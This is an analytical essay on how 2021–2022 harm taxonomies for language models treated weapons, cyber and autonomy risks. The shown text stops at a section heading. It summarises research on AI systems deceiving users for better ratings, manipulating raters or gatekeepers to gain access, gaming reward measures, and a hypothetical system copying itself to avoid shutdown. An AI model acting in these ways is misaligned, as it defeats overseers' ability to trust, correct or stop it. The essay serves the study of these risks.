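# Harm taxonomies for language models in 2021 and 2022, and how they placed weapons, cyber and autonomy risks

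## What the harm taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 were

A harm taxonomy sorts the possible harms of a technology into named categories. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at universities and AI companies published the first broad taxonomies for language models, which are programs trained to predict text and can therefore write, answer questions and produce code. These taxonomies mostly covered discrimination, exclusion, misinformation, privacy and environmental harm. Help with making weapons, attacks on computer systems and AI systems acting on their own were covered briefly, described as future risks, or left out. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on the taxonomies' purpose and partly on what anyone could have known about the models at the time.

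### What a language model could do in 2021

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is then a product:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to make real text from the training collection more probable. This objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones or civil sentences from abusive ones, which explains much of what the taxonomies contain.

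GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI, set off the discussion. It had 175 billion parameters, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that a user could describe a task in ordinary words, add a few worked examples, and get the model to continue the pattern with no further training. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. It could do three-digit arithmetic and write short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. It did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, which left little room for long tasks.

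In December 2021, DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, announced Gopher, a larger model with 280 billion parameters and the same 2,048-token window. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested it on 152 tasks and found that it beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could be compared. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. Larger models were also more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text.

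The first code assistants arrived during this period. OpenAI made Codex by training a GPT model further on public code, and a version of it went into GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code as they type. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, each with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if the model's program passed them. GPT-3 solved none, while Codex solved 28.8% on a single try and, given 100 tries per problem, produced at least one working program for 70.2%. The second figure matters for misuse because anyone who can test the programs can discard the failures. But the problems were short, self-contained functions, some about as hard as a simple job-interview question, and Codex had trouble when a description combined many operations in sequence.

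In the summer of 2021, informed observers knew of language models that wrote fluent short texts, got facts wrong without warning, and sometimes produced small pieces of working code. No published result showed a model carrying out a long project.

### The documents

Nine publications make up most of this literature:

- February 2021: Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, summarised a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI, Stanford University and others had held the previous October.
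- March 2021: Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were getting too big, starting from their environmental cost and their training data.
- July 2021: Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, described three ways a chatbot can do harm: it produces offensive talk, it goes along with a user's offensive talk, or it gives bad advice when someone's safety is at stake.
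- August 2021: Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, surveyed from Stanford the whole class of models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.
- December 2021: Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, set out DeepMind's taxonomy of 21 risks.
- June 2022: Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, gave the shorter conference version.
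- 2022: Maribeth Rauh and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, described the characteristics of harmful text as a guide for people building tests.
- 2022: Renee Shelby and colleagues sorted the harms of algorithmic systems in general, language models among them.
- November 2022: Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford released HELM, a test suite that scored models on bias and toxicity as well as accuracy.

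Only some of these are strictly taxonomies. The first is a record of a conversation, and HELM is a set of measurements. They are grouped here because each involved deciding which harms deserved attention, and because the same people kept reading and writing them. Rauh also co-wrote the DeepMind taxonomy, and Liang the Stanford survey. The DeepMind team cited all four of the earlier 2021 documents as work to build on. A harm left out of one document could therefore easily be left out of the next.

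The workshop record also shows that opinion was unsettled at the start. One participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and the first system where it was not dumb to ask whether it was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can learn whatever a human can. Others doubted that it understood language in any useful sense. Several thought that developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. Tamkin and colleagues report that the discussion of misuse was mostly about disinformation, and that participants disagreed over whether a model would be cheaper than paid human writers. A more basic difficulty was that GPT-3 accepts any text as input, so nobody could list in advance everything it might do.

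### What the words mean

A harm is damage to a person, a group, a society or the environment, and a risk is the possibility of a harm. The taxonomies use both words loosely, and their "risks" are often things that models were already doing. They also include more kinds of damage than a safety engineer might expect. The DeepMind team distinguish allocational harm, where a system helps to deny people jobs, credit or other resources, from representational harm, where it stereotypes or demeans them.

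A "sociotechnical" approach treats a harm as the joint product of a technical system and the people and institutions around it. Dinan and colleagues describe a sociotechnical system as the combination of users, developers and technology. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model repeats a social norm from its training text, people pick up the phrasing, and their writing becomes training text for later models, which entrenches the norm. Testing the model alone would miss most of this process. Bommasani and colleagues add that it is much harder to reason about the social effects of a general model, which others may adapt to unforeseen uses, than about those of a particular product with particular users.

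The approach can cover weapons and cyberattacks. Whether a model's advice leads to a working weapon, for example, depends on materials, skills, laboratories and police, which are all as much social factors as technical ones.

Weapons risk means a model helping to make or run weapons, whether chemical, biological, nuclear or autonomous. Cyber risk means a model helping to attack computer systems, or attacking them itself. Both usually involve malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. How serious the model's help is depends on its uplift, meaning how much better the person does at the harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine or a textbook. Before that term came into use, Tamkin and colleagues closed their list of research topics by asking how cheap and easy misuse would be compared with other ways of reaching the same end.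 A dangerous capability is a model ability that could contribute to harm on a very large scale.

Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system that acts on its own, over many steps, against the intentions of its developers or users. It can occur even if nobody involved is malicious. For example, a company might tell a system to keep a service running, and the system might copy itself to other machines so that nobody can switch it off.

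Autonomy risk, in the sense of AI systems escaping control, is easy to confuse with harm to a person's own autonomy, which the taxonomies do discuss. Personal autonomy is the ability to form beliefs and make choices without deception or manipulation. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a model that gives someone a false belief threatens "personal autonomy", and that imitations of a particular person could help a campaigner find the message most likely to persuade that person. They also worry about the autonomy of workers whose jobs are reduced to checking a machine's output. A search of the taxonomies for "autonomy" will therefore turn up passages about people losing autonomy that are unrelated to AI systems escaping control.

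### DeepMind's taxonomy

The DeepMind report is the most comprehensive of the 2021 documents specifically about language models, and the most like a catalogue. Its 23 authors began work in autumn 2020, a few months after the GPT-3 paper, and finished in summer 2021, around when Codex appeared. It came out in December, the same month as the Gopher paper, with which it shares several authors.

DeepMind researchers from different disciplines first held horizon-scanning workshops to collect harms already seen in language models and imagine ones that might follow. They then reviewed the literature to add detail to the entries and look for gaps. The sources they name include work in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, philosophy, political science, and race and gender studies, as well as civil society reports and news articles. They do not name computer security, biology or arms control, although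 the report cites some security research. The participants' knowledge and reading limited which harms they could foresee, and this may partly explain which ones they listed.

The team covered the harms of operating a model and left out most of those from training it, such as the working conditions of the people who label data. They dealt only with text, not images or robots, and set aside risks that seemed to need abilities several years away.

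The table gives the six areas and the 21 risks of the 2021 report, divided by the label that each risk carries there.

| Area | Labelled "observed" | Labelled "anticipated" |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
| II. Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
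| III. Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users into unethical or illegal acts | None |
| IV. Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud, scams and manipulation; code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes reinforced by an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust |
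| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of running models; unequal access to the benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

The second area is information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks that arise from spreading true information. The term could cover a recipe for a nerve agent, but in this taxonomy it mostly covers privacy and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets, military plans and security flaws.

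Most entries open with a short invented exchange between a user and a model. In one, the user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether this is dangerous. The model answers that it is probably a hangover. A footnote identifies these as signs of an aneurysm that call for emergency help. The entry then describes the problem in general, cites evidence and adds complications. The evidence in this case comes from a medical chatbot built on GPT-3. When testers posing as a patient asked whether they should kill themselves, it replied that it thought they should.

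The report also names a mechanism for each of its six areas. In the first three, harm comes from a model doing roughly what its training rewards, which is reproducing patterns in text, including hateful, private and false ones. In the fourth, a person sets out to do harm. The fifth arises from conversation, and the sixth from wide use that benefits some groups more than others. None of the six is a system pursuing an aim of its own. The closest example comes under the exploitation of trust, where Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which two programs trained to negotiate with each other learned to deceive without being designed to.

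### What "observed" and "anticipated" meant

Weidinger and colleagues include both observed and anticipated risks in their taxonomy, and define the two labels in the 2022 conference version. An observed risk is one for which there is already evidence in language models, while an anticipated risk has not yet been seen in them but is likely enough to merit attention. In the 2021 report, they recommend mitigation strategies and tests for observed risks, and more study of how likely anticipated risks are and in what circumstances they would occur. They expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time, and called the list a starting point that would need updating.

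Still, the label mattered, because the conference version discusses the mechanism, evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk but only sketches the anticipated ones. Malicious use was the only area in which every risk, four in all, was labelled anticipated in 2021, so cyberattacks and weapons had the same status as scams and surveillance.

The distinction between the labels was loose. "Observed" did not require that anyone had been harmed, or that the evidence came from a language model. For the risk of leading users into unethical acts, the evidence was that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues to descriptions of behaviour. The entry on gendered assistants relies largely on evidence from voice products, most of which did not use language models at the time, as the report notes.

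The labelling of disinformation was similarly loose. In 2021 the team labelled it anticipated, even though they reported that a student's blog post written with GPT-3 had reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News with few readers noticing that a model wrote it. In 2022 they changed the label to observed, relying mainly on studies and news stories that the earlier report had already cited. They also moved unequal access to the benefits of language models from observed to anticipated. (The conference version still gives the total number of risks as 21, though it has headings for only 20.) These labels were judgements based on thin evidence, and another team could reasonably have chosen differently.

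### Four ways of placing the risks

Researchers who wrote about AI harms in these two years treated weapons, cyber and autonomy risks in four ways. Some gave them a minor entry, as the DeepMind team did when it listed code for cyberattacks and weapons as one of 21 entries. Some postponed them, as the same team did with autonomy risk in the same document, referring readers interested in superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to other books and papers. A third group left them out, usually because they were examining something else, such as the drawbacks of larger models or the way chatbots behave. A fourth group, working in a largely separate literature on AI safety, focused on catastrophic hazards and organised the other problems around them.

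## Cyber and weapons as minor entries under malicious use

DeepMind's 2021 report covers cyberattacks and weapons in a single entry under malicious use. In the entry's invented exchange, a user asks for a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a harmless one, that will hack and alter the computer systems of the Panama Canal Authority. Weidinger and colleagues wrote out sample model answers for disinformation and scams, but here they note only that the model supplies functional or near-functional code.

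The three-sentence argument is that code from a language model still needs a person to select and correct it, but as models grow, coding tools may produce simple working programs with less and less human help. Somebody could then use them to write malware or help code harmful technologies such as "autonomous weapon systems".

Nothing else in the entry concerns weapons. The team have in mind a weapon that runs on software, some of it written by the model. They do not say which part the model would write, or who would want such a weapon but lack the programmers to build it. The rest of the report mentions weapons only in summaries of this entry and in a warning that bad legal advice about owning them could lead a user to commit a crime. The report never mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

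For evidence, the team cite GitHub Copilot. In OpenAI's own hazard analysis, its creators suggest that such tools could make polymorphic malware cheaper to develop. Polymorphic malware changes its features to avoid detection, so a defender who can recognise one copy may miss the next. The longest paragraph in the entry is about disinformation. Priyanka Ranade and colleagues had used GPT-2 to write false reports of cyber threats, and expert analysts believed them. An attacker could use such reports to keep defenders busy with bugs that do not exist. This is the only experimental result in the entry, and it shows a real way for a language model to help an attacker, but it concerns deceiving people, which the report covers at length elsewhere, rather than writing code.

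The entry on cyberattacks and weapons runs to a little over 200 words, about a sixth the length of the one on stereotypes and unfair discrimination. An appendix listing the evidence for each risk gives one reference for cyberattacks and weapons and eleven for stereotypes and discrimination. The entry was less neglected than these figures alone suggest, because length seems to have followed the amount of published research more than any view about which harms were worse. Exclusionary norms, which the team labelled "observed", also have one reference, and inequality and job quality have none. The entry on leading users into unethical acts, another observed risk, is shorter than the one on cyberattacks.

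### The other malicious uses

The entry is thin compared with its neighbours, where Weidinger and colleagues explain how a model would make harms easier to carry out. For disinformation, a model can write hundreds of drafts and one person can pick the best. They thought the biggest danger was probably the creation of false majorities. In 2017, automated submissions overwhelmed a US government consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A language model could word each fake submission differently.

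In the entry on scams, the team note that bulk email is already cheap to send, so a model saves little there. The expense comes when a victim replies, because most scammers then switch from automated messages to a person. A model that could keep the conversation going for a few more rounds would identify gullible people cheaply. The team also describe how someone could train a model on a person's past messages, try different approaches on it, and send the real person whichever worked best. They compare this to a known attack on neural networks whose inner workings are hidden, in which the attacker builds a similar network, finds inputs that fool it, and uses them on the original.

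Surveillance gets a similar treatment. Sifting through what a population writes used to take millions of human analysts. A language model can learn to recognise a particular kind of text from a few examples. Social networks were already using such models to find hate speech, and a government could use the same technique to find its critics.

The cyber entry makes one claim of this kind, about polymorphic malware, and takes it from OpenAI. There is no such claim about weapons. Judging the weapons risk would require knowing what normally stops people from building a weapon and which of those obstacles a language model might remove. The team caution more generally that a language model may not be enough to cause any of these harms by itself, and that someone may have to build a more specialised tool around it.

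### What changed in 2022

The conference version of June 2022 reduced the entry to two sentences.

| | December 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use" | Code for "cyber security threats" |
| Opening example | A trojan for the Panama Canal Authority's systems | None |
| Why the risk might grow | Coding tools will need less human help | Left out |
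| Weapons | Code for autonomous weapon systems | Left out of the entry, though a summary table still has the phrase "weaponisation or production of malicious code" |
| Malware | Polymorphic malware may become cheaper | The same |
| Fake threat reports | An experiment with GPT-2 and expert analysts | The conclusion only |
| Label | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Safeguards | None in the entry; a later discussion covers access, publication and regulation | None in the entry; the introduction to malicious uses recommends controlled access and monitoring |

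The whole paper was much shorter, and the entry on stereotypes also shrank to about a third of its former length. But lack of space does not fully explain the omission of weapons, since a phrase would have been enough to keep them. Weidinger and colleagues give no reason, but they say the paper focuses on risks appearing in current models, and they had never cited evidence connecting language models with weapons software. The omission was reasonable by that standard, but it left later editors with no weapons entry to update.

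Disinformation, by contrast, received its own discussion of evidence and mitigation once the DeepMind team had relabelled it as an observed risk. They recommended limiting and monitoring the use of models, and considered tools to detect machine-written text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had found that Grover, a model that could write fake news, was also the best at detecting its own output. The DeepMind team also noted that the same text might be entertainment or propaganda depending on the user's purpose, which a developer may be unable to find out without invading the user's privacy.

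The new label went beyond the evidence. The entry is about disinformation becoming cheaper and more effective, but the team still treated cost as an open question, since hiring people might remain cheaper than using models. Researchers had shown only that models could write convincing falsehoods. By that standard, the fake threat reports that GPT-2 wrote, which fooled expert readers, could also have counted as an observed cyber risk. A summary table in the conference paper also cites OpenAI's Codex paper for cybersecurity, in a column for evidence from large language models. "Anticipated" was a fair label for the malware part of the cyber entry, because the entry cites nobody who had got a model to write an effective attack.

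### Information hazards

Weapons knowledge could also have fit in the taxonomy under information hazards. The definition Weidinger and colleagues used in 2021 includes true information that may "enable some agent to cause harm", and their first examples were telling a person how to avoid taxes, exploit someone or cover up a crime.

Two of the area's three entries deal only with privacy. The other, on "sensitive information", opens with a user asking for NASA's biggest security vulnerability, which the model works out by analysing many documents. The team suggest that future models might combine scattered facts to reveal a military strategy or a business secret. They also note that GPT-2's training data included discussions of software security flaws, some perhaps never fixed, which a model might reveal to an attacker. In another example, a user asks which members of parliament are most likely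 to accept a bribe. The information hazards area therefore also includes malicious use and a form of cyber risk.

This reasoning could have been extended to weapons almost unchanged. The team argue that a model can make information accessible to people who lack the data or the tools to search for it. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological or chemical weapon might be public but scattered, technical and hard to interpret, and a model that gathered and explained it could help someone without revealing any secrets. In an example close to this, the team imagine a user asking for the most reliable way to commit suicide, and observe that an accurate answer would be a poor one because the model should have suggested a helpline. If the user wanted to kill other people, an accurate answer would be an information hazard of the most serious kind.

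We can only guess why nobody took that step. Most of the examples concern information that somebody is entitled to keep private, such as a patient's diagnosis or a company's plans, so it is easy to see who is harmed when it gets out. But dangerous technical knowledge may have no owner, and parts of it may be available in any university library.

In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues narrowed information hazards to the spread of "private or sensitive information" and dropped the clause about enabling someone to cause harm. They also cut the examples about crime, suicide, bribery and software flaws, but kept one sentence on military and business secrets. They added a report that Copilot had leaked working API keys, which are secret codes that give a program access to an online service. A thief could use such a key to get into someone else's account, so this evidence from a real product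 was clearly relevant to computer security. The team placed it under privacy leaks and still listed the cyber entry as anticipated.

The choice of examples also affected the remedies. The main technical remedy is differential privacy, which trains a model in a way that limits what anyone can learn from it about a particular person. It can protect a phone number that appears in one document, but it would do little about a laboratory method described in hundreds of papers, because the model does not depend on any one of them. For dangerous knowledge, a developer would need other measures, such as removing whole subjects from the training text or teaching the model to refuse certain questions.

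### Misuse in the Stanford report and the GPT-3 workshop

In the longer Stanford survey, Bommasani and colleagues separate misuse from security. They cover misuse in about four pages of the part on society, compared with six for inequity and fairness, six for the environment and nine for the ethics of scale. In the introduction, they describe the concern about misuse as the amplification of disinformation.

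Security and privacy share another four pages or so in the technical part. The introduction links security to the unexpected ways in which these models fail. The concern there is with weaknesses in the model itself, which DeepMind's cyber entry doesn't cover. That entry is about people using a model to attack something else. The two concerns are connected by what the Stanford authors call homogenization. By 2021, developers were building almost all the leading language systems by adapting one of a few foundation models, and every adapted system could inherit the original's flaws. An attacker who found a weakness in one of those models might therefore be able to exploit it in many products.

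Bommasani and colleagues also mention that researchers were applying the same type of model to protein sequences and organic molecules, as an example of different sciences adopting the same methods. They devote a chapter to uses in healthcare and biomedicine. So the connection between these models and biology was well known in 2021, but in the introduction they present it as an opportunity and do not include it in their account of misuse.

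The GPT-3 workshop that Tamkin and colleagues recorded influenced the DeepMind entries in a different way. In the conference version, Weidinger and colleagues repeat the workshop's point that listing every misuse is impossible, and immediately recommend that developers be careful about whom they give access to and monitor what users do. If no list of misuses can be complete, it makes sense to rely on a safeguard that does not need a complete list, and this is a respectable reason for keeping individual entries short.

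### Was a minor entry enough?

The DeepMind team could reasonably reply that they set out to structure the possible risks, not rank them. They did not score the 21 entries for severity or probability. Their reader's guide advises anyone with one minute to study a summary table. The table gives each risk a single line, so cyberattacks and weapons take up as much space as stereotypes, and someone looking for possible harms would find them there.

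To its credit, the team also labelled the risk "anticipated", which made clear how little anyone had shown. In 2021 its evidence was working code from Codex, a suggestion about malware and an experiment with false reports. A long entry would have had to rely on speculation, and readers might have mistaken the detail for knowledge.

The promise to revise the list is less convincing given how the 2022 revision turned out. Weidinger and colleagues upgraded disinformation and added recent research to several other entries, including work on models that search the internet and cite sources. They added no new evidence to the cyber entry and dropped weapons from it. They mentioned the leaked API keys elsewhere in the paper but did not connect them with cyber risk. Editors improve the entries they pay attention to, and this team did not include computer security among the fields they said they had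 surveyed.

A deeper problem is that tests and mitigation were reserved for risks labelled "observed". Waiting for observation makes sense for stereotypes, because ordinary use of a model soon produces examples, and researchers can produce more with a few prompts. Help with malware or weapons is harder to notice. People who receive it are unlikely to report it, and most researchers could not tell whether it was any good, so somebody with the right expertise has to look for it. If testing waits until a risk has been observed, and only testing is likely to reveal it, the risk may stay labelled "anticipated" long after it has become real.

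In 2021, a security team could have tested Codex for cyber risks by running its programs, as Chen and colleagues had done, but on tasks that were harmless stand-ins for the components of an attack. The model would probably have failed most of the harder tasks, but even failures would have provided a baseline for later models. Weapons risks would have been harder to test, because the entry did not describe any task that a tester could set.

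Controlled access and monitoring apply to malware as much as to propaganda, so the complaint that a thin entry produced no safeguard is only partly right. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues also mention regulation and responsible publication, and they suggest asking early whether a tool would cause harm by performing accurately. Their example is surveillance, but the question is just as important for cyberattacks, because greater accuracy makes a model that writes malware more dangerous, even though it makes one that gives bad medical advice safer.

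Controlled access works only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Even then, monitoring may not reveal a user's purpose, because a security tester and an attacker may ask for exactly the same program. The team had noticed the same problem with disinformation.

In the same conference paper, Weidinger and colleagues recommend filtering the training text to reduce stereotypes and hate speech. To prevent harm from bad medical or legal advice, they suggest building models that give no answer in sensitive domains. They could have proposed either measure for weapons and malware too, but their summary table lists only monitoring and limits on access as safeguards against malicious use.

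## Risks postponed because they needed stronger models

DeepMind's taxonomy had a short entry on cyberattacks and weapons but none on autonomy risk. In a passage on the report's limitations, Weidinger and colleagues set aside a larger group of risks that seemed to need stronger models. This group included autonomy risk, though they did not reject it by name.

### The two scope statements

In the 2021 passage, Weidinger and colleagues exclude risks that they expect to depend on capabilities "several years in the future", for example because those capabilities are "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". They also exclude risks that depend on superintelligence. They do not say how many years they mean, or how large an improvement counts as a step change.

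Weidinger and colleagues narrowed the rule for the conference version of June 2022. They limit the paper to risks "appearing in current state of the art LMs" (language models) and refer readers elsewhere for superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Taken literally, the new rule excludes risks that were still a year or two away, which the 2021 rule allowed.

The team did not take it literally, because they kept their "anticipated" risks, which nobody had yet seen in language models. They say they drew these from assessments of other language technologies. For example, swindlers already sent automated emails and governments already censored what people wrote online, so it was easy to imagine a language model making either harm cheaper to carry out. Autonomy risk had almost no such history. The team seem to have included future risks more readily when they were worse versions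 of familiar harms.

In both versions, the team left out images and robots, which also excluded accidents involving machines controlled by a model, however soon they might happen.

### The recommended reading

For the risks they left out, the team named three works in 2021: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a 2012 paper on an "Oracle AI" by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, and *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper of March 2021 by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues. An Oracle AI is a machine at least as intelligent as a human that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that it would be safer than an unrestricted machine but still dangerous. In 2022 the team dropped the Oracle paper and added *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) that covers the problems researchers expected AGI to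 cause, ideas for solving them, and predictions of when AGI would arrive.

Of these four works, only the March 2021 paper is about language models. Four of its six authors (Zachary Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving) also wrote the taxonomy, which was unfinished when the paper came out.

Kenton and colleagues argue that "language agents", AI systems that can act only by producing text, can do serious harm. Earlier work on AI safety had mostly imagined robots or game-playing programs, perhaps because researchers thought that a system limited to text posed little serious danger. Kenton and colleagues describe four kinds of bad behaviour that can follow when developers make a mistake in specifying what they want, whether in the training data, the training process, or how the system should behave in situations unlike those it trained on.

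"Alignment of Language Agents" defines deception more carefully than the other risks it covers, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. An agent deceives a person when what it writes or withholds leads them to respond in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if something false were true. "Benefit" can mean a better score on the objective that the developers used in training. Suppose an agent earns its score from user ratings, tells a user that it has checked a booking when it has not, and gets a high rating. Under this definition the agent has deceived the user, whether or not it intended to, while a false statement that gained it nothing would only be an error.

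Manipulation also requires a benefit to the agent, but here the person responds because the agent has bypassed their reasoning, given them a faulty belief or emotion, or put them under pressure. Kenton and colleagues worry most about two cases. An agent might manipulate the people who rate it into giving it higher ratings, or it might persuade a human gatekeeper to give it unrestricted internet access or control of physical equipment. The second case is clearly an autonomy risk, because the system gains powers that its developers meant to withhold.

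In objective gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the measure of success. Kenton and colleagues already had an example from a language model. Researchers had trained it to summarise texts, using a second model that predicted how people would rate each summary. With enough training, it produced summaries that the second model scored highly but people rated poorly.

The last kind of behaviour is harmful content, such as an agent accidentally telling someone how to make weapons or avoid paying taxes. The taxonomy's later discussion of information hazards includes the tax example but not the weapons one.

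Weidinger and colleagues cite this paper as literature on long-term risks, which is odd because Kenton and colleagues deliberately dropped the assumption of human-level intelligence so that they could consider "current systems, and the risks we already face from them". Kenton and colleagues also suggest that, given recent progress, language agents might become capable sooner than people had thought, and that digital products spread faster than physical ones. The same researchers thus described some of these problems as current in March and as belonging to the distant future by the end of the year.

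### The Stanford chapter on AI safety

The Stanford survey by Bommasani and colleagues gave AI safety more space, with its own chapter of about four pages. The chapter's lead author, Alex Tamkin, had also led the summary of the GPT-3 workshop. He and his co-authors write that current foundation models "may be far from posing" large-scale risks to communities or societies, then spend most of the chapter explaining how later models might pose them.

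The chapter first discusses goal-directed behaviour. Researchers had usually worried about systems trained to maximise a reward, which can find unwelcome ways of getting it. One program for landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying huge forces that exploited a flaw in its simulator. A system with a goal also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal. A language model only learns to predict text, but much of that text comes from people pursuing goals, such as persuading a reader. To predict it well, a model may acquire a general ability to reason and argue, which the right prompt could bring out. Goal-directed behaviour might therefore appear even though nobody trained the model for it. The chapter adds that training many agents together in a rich simulated world could encourage deception and strategic planning.

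"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" describes two ways models could cause catastrophe, meaning death or great loss of welfare on a global scale or across generations. First, a model running an important system could fail in an unfamiliar situation. It might set off weapons and start a conflict, or wreck an energy system. A backup could fail for the same reason if it depends on the same foundation model, as many products may. Second, institutions could use models to maximise a simple measure such as profit or GDP, and do environmental or geopolitical damage in the process.

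Neither route requires superintelligence, and the first requires only that people trust an unreliable model with too much. In the chapter, the weapon goes off by accident, whereas in DeepMind's entry a malicious user gets help with weapons code.

The authors had reason to write the cautious "may be far from." They give three reasons it is hard to know what a foundation model can do: people may use it in countless unexpected ways, its abilities change unpredictably as it gets larger, and even one model's ability at one task is hard to pin down. For example, GPT-3 did addition much better when users put commas in the numbers. Since nobody can try every prompt, the authors conclude that it is hard to be sure any task is beyond a current model, which makes it equally hard to be sure that the catastrophic risks are far away.

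### Reasons for waiting

The most obvious reason to postpone a risk is to wait for evidence of it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They also cite critics who thought speculation about human extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing. This argument had force in 2021. Researchers could show that GPT-3 linked Muslims with terrorism, and developers could start working on the problem immediately. Researchers had arguments and small experiments about AI systems escaping control. Listing both kinds of risk together might have made the documented harms look speculative as well.

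The 2021 rule excluded risks that were several years away, which required predicting when the necessary capabilities would arrive. Such forecasts were unreliable. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a prompt had surprised the field, and if experts could not describe the abilities of an existing model, their guesses about one four years away were worth little. Poor forecasting was also an argument for postponing these risks, but it would be a better reason to list them with a warning that their timing is uncertain.

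The DeepMind team's best defence for leaving out misaligned agents is probably division of labour. Kenton and colleagues call their paper complementary to the work of Bender, Tamkin and their co-authors, and they leave malicious use, unequal benefits and job losses to others. The DeepMind team could reasonably leave misaligned agents to Kenton and colleagues, especially as the two teams shared some members.

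But Kenton and colleagues left out malicious use, and the taxonomy left out systems that act on their own, so neither covers a person who sets an AI agent to attack a computer network and lets it run. Readers also have to follow the taxonomy's reference to Kenton and colleagues to learn about the risks it left out, and that reference doesn't appear in the summary table.

### The case against waiting

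Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the taxonomy supports foresight, with the aim of resolving problems "that can be identified in advance". In 2022 they again described their aim as exercising and sharing foresight. Given that aim, they could justify omitting a problem that had not happened yet only if they had some reason to think that people could not usefully prepare for it.

The usual argument for early preparation comes from David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, who in 1980 described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time people know what harm the technology does, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. The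 argument was already known in AI ethics when the DeepMind team were finishing their report. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, published in July 2021, includes it and concludes that developers should carry most of the responsibility because they can still make changes early on.

Language models fit the second half of the dilemma well. In 2021 a few companies controlled the largest models and could decide who used them and for what. Once other businesses have built products on a model, its developer cannot withdraw an ability without breaking those products, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot withdraw abilities at all.

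The first half of the dilemma, that early knowledge is poor, supports those who wanted to wait. Collingridge did not think this made control hopeless, and he favoured measures that people can adjust as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests either keeping regulation flexible or trying to predict a technology's possible futures early on. A taxonomy is a very easy way to record such predictions. An entry on autonomy risk as short as the one on cyberattacks would have taken little space and committed nobody to stopping research. Collingridge's dilemma is a good reason to write down a speculative harm and decide what to watch for, even though it is a weak reason to ban the technology.

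Other researchers were doing this too. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* came out in June 2022, the same month as DeepMind's conference paper. It includes the possibility that AI will speed up biotechnology and make it easier to produce dangerous pathogens with little expertise. It also applies Collingridge's reasoning, arguing that governments can keep up with technology only if people anticipate its effects.

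DeepMind's position later changed. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out how the company, by then Google DeepMind, planned to prevent severe harm. Kenton was one of the core contributors. The paper describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities involved, because they cannot wait for the harm to happen. Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

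Shah and colleagues still postpone some things, including new risks from superintelligence, but they use a different test from the 2021 team. They include a risk if they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and they plan for capabilities that could plausibly appear as developers scale up their models over the next several rounds. Their approach shows that a team can limit its scope without requiring that risks already appear in current models, though it does not prove the 2021 team wrong, since Shah and colleagues had seen much stronger models. Kenton and colleagues had already explained in 2021 how ordinary training mistakes could produce deception and manipulation, so those risks might well have passed the 2025 test even then.

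### Four meanings of "long-term"

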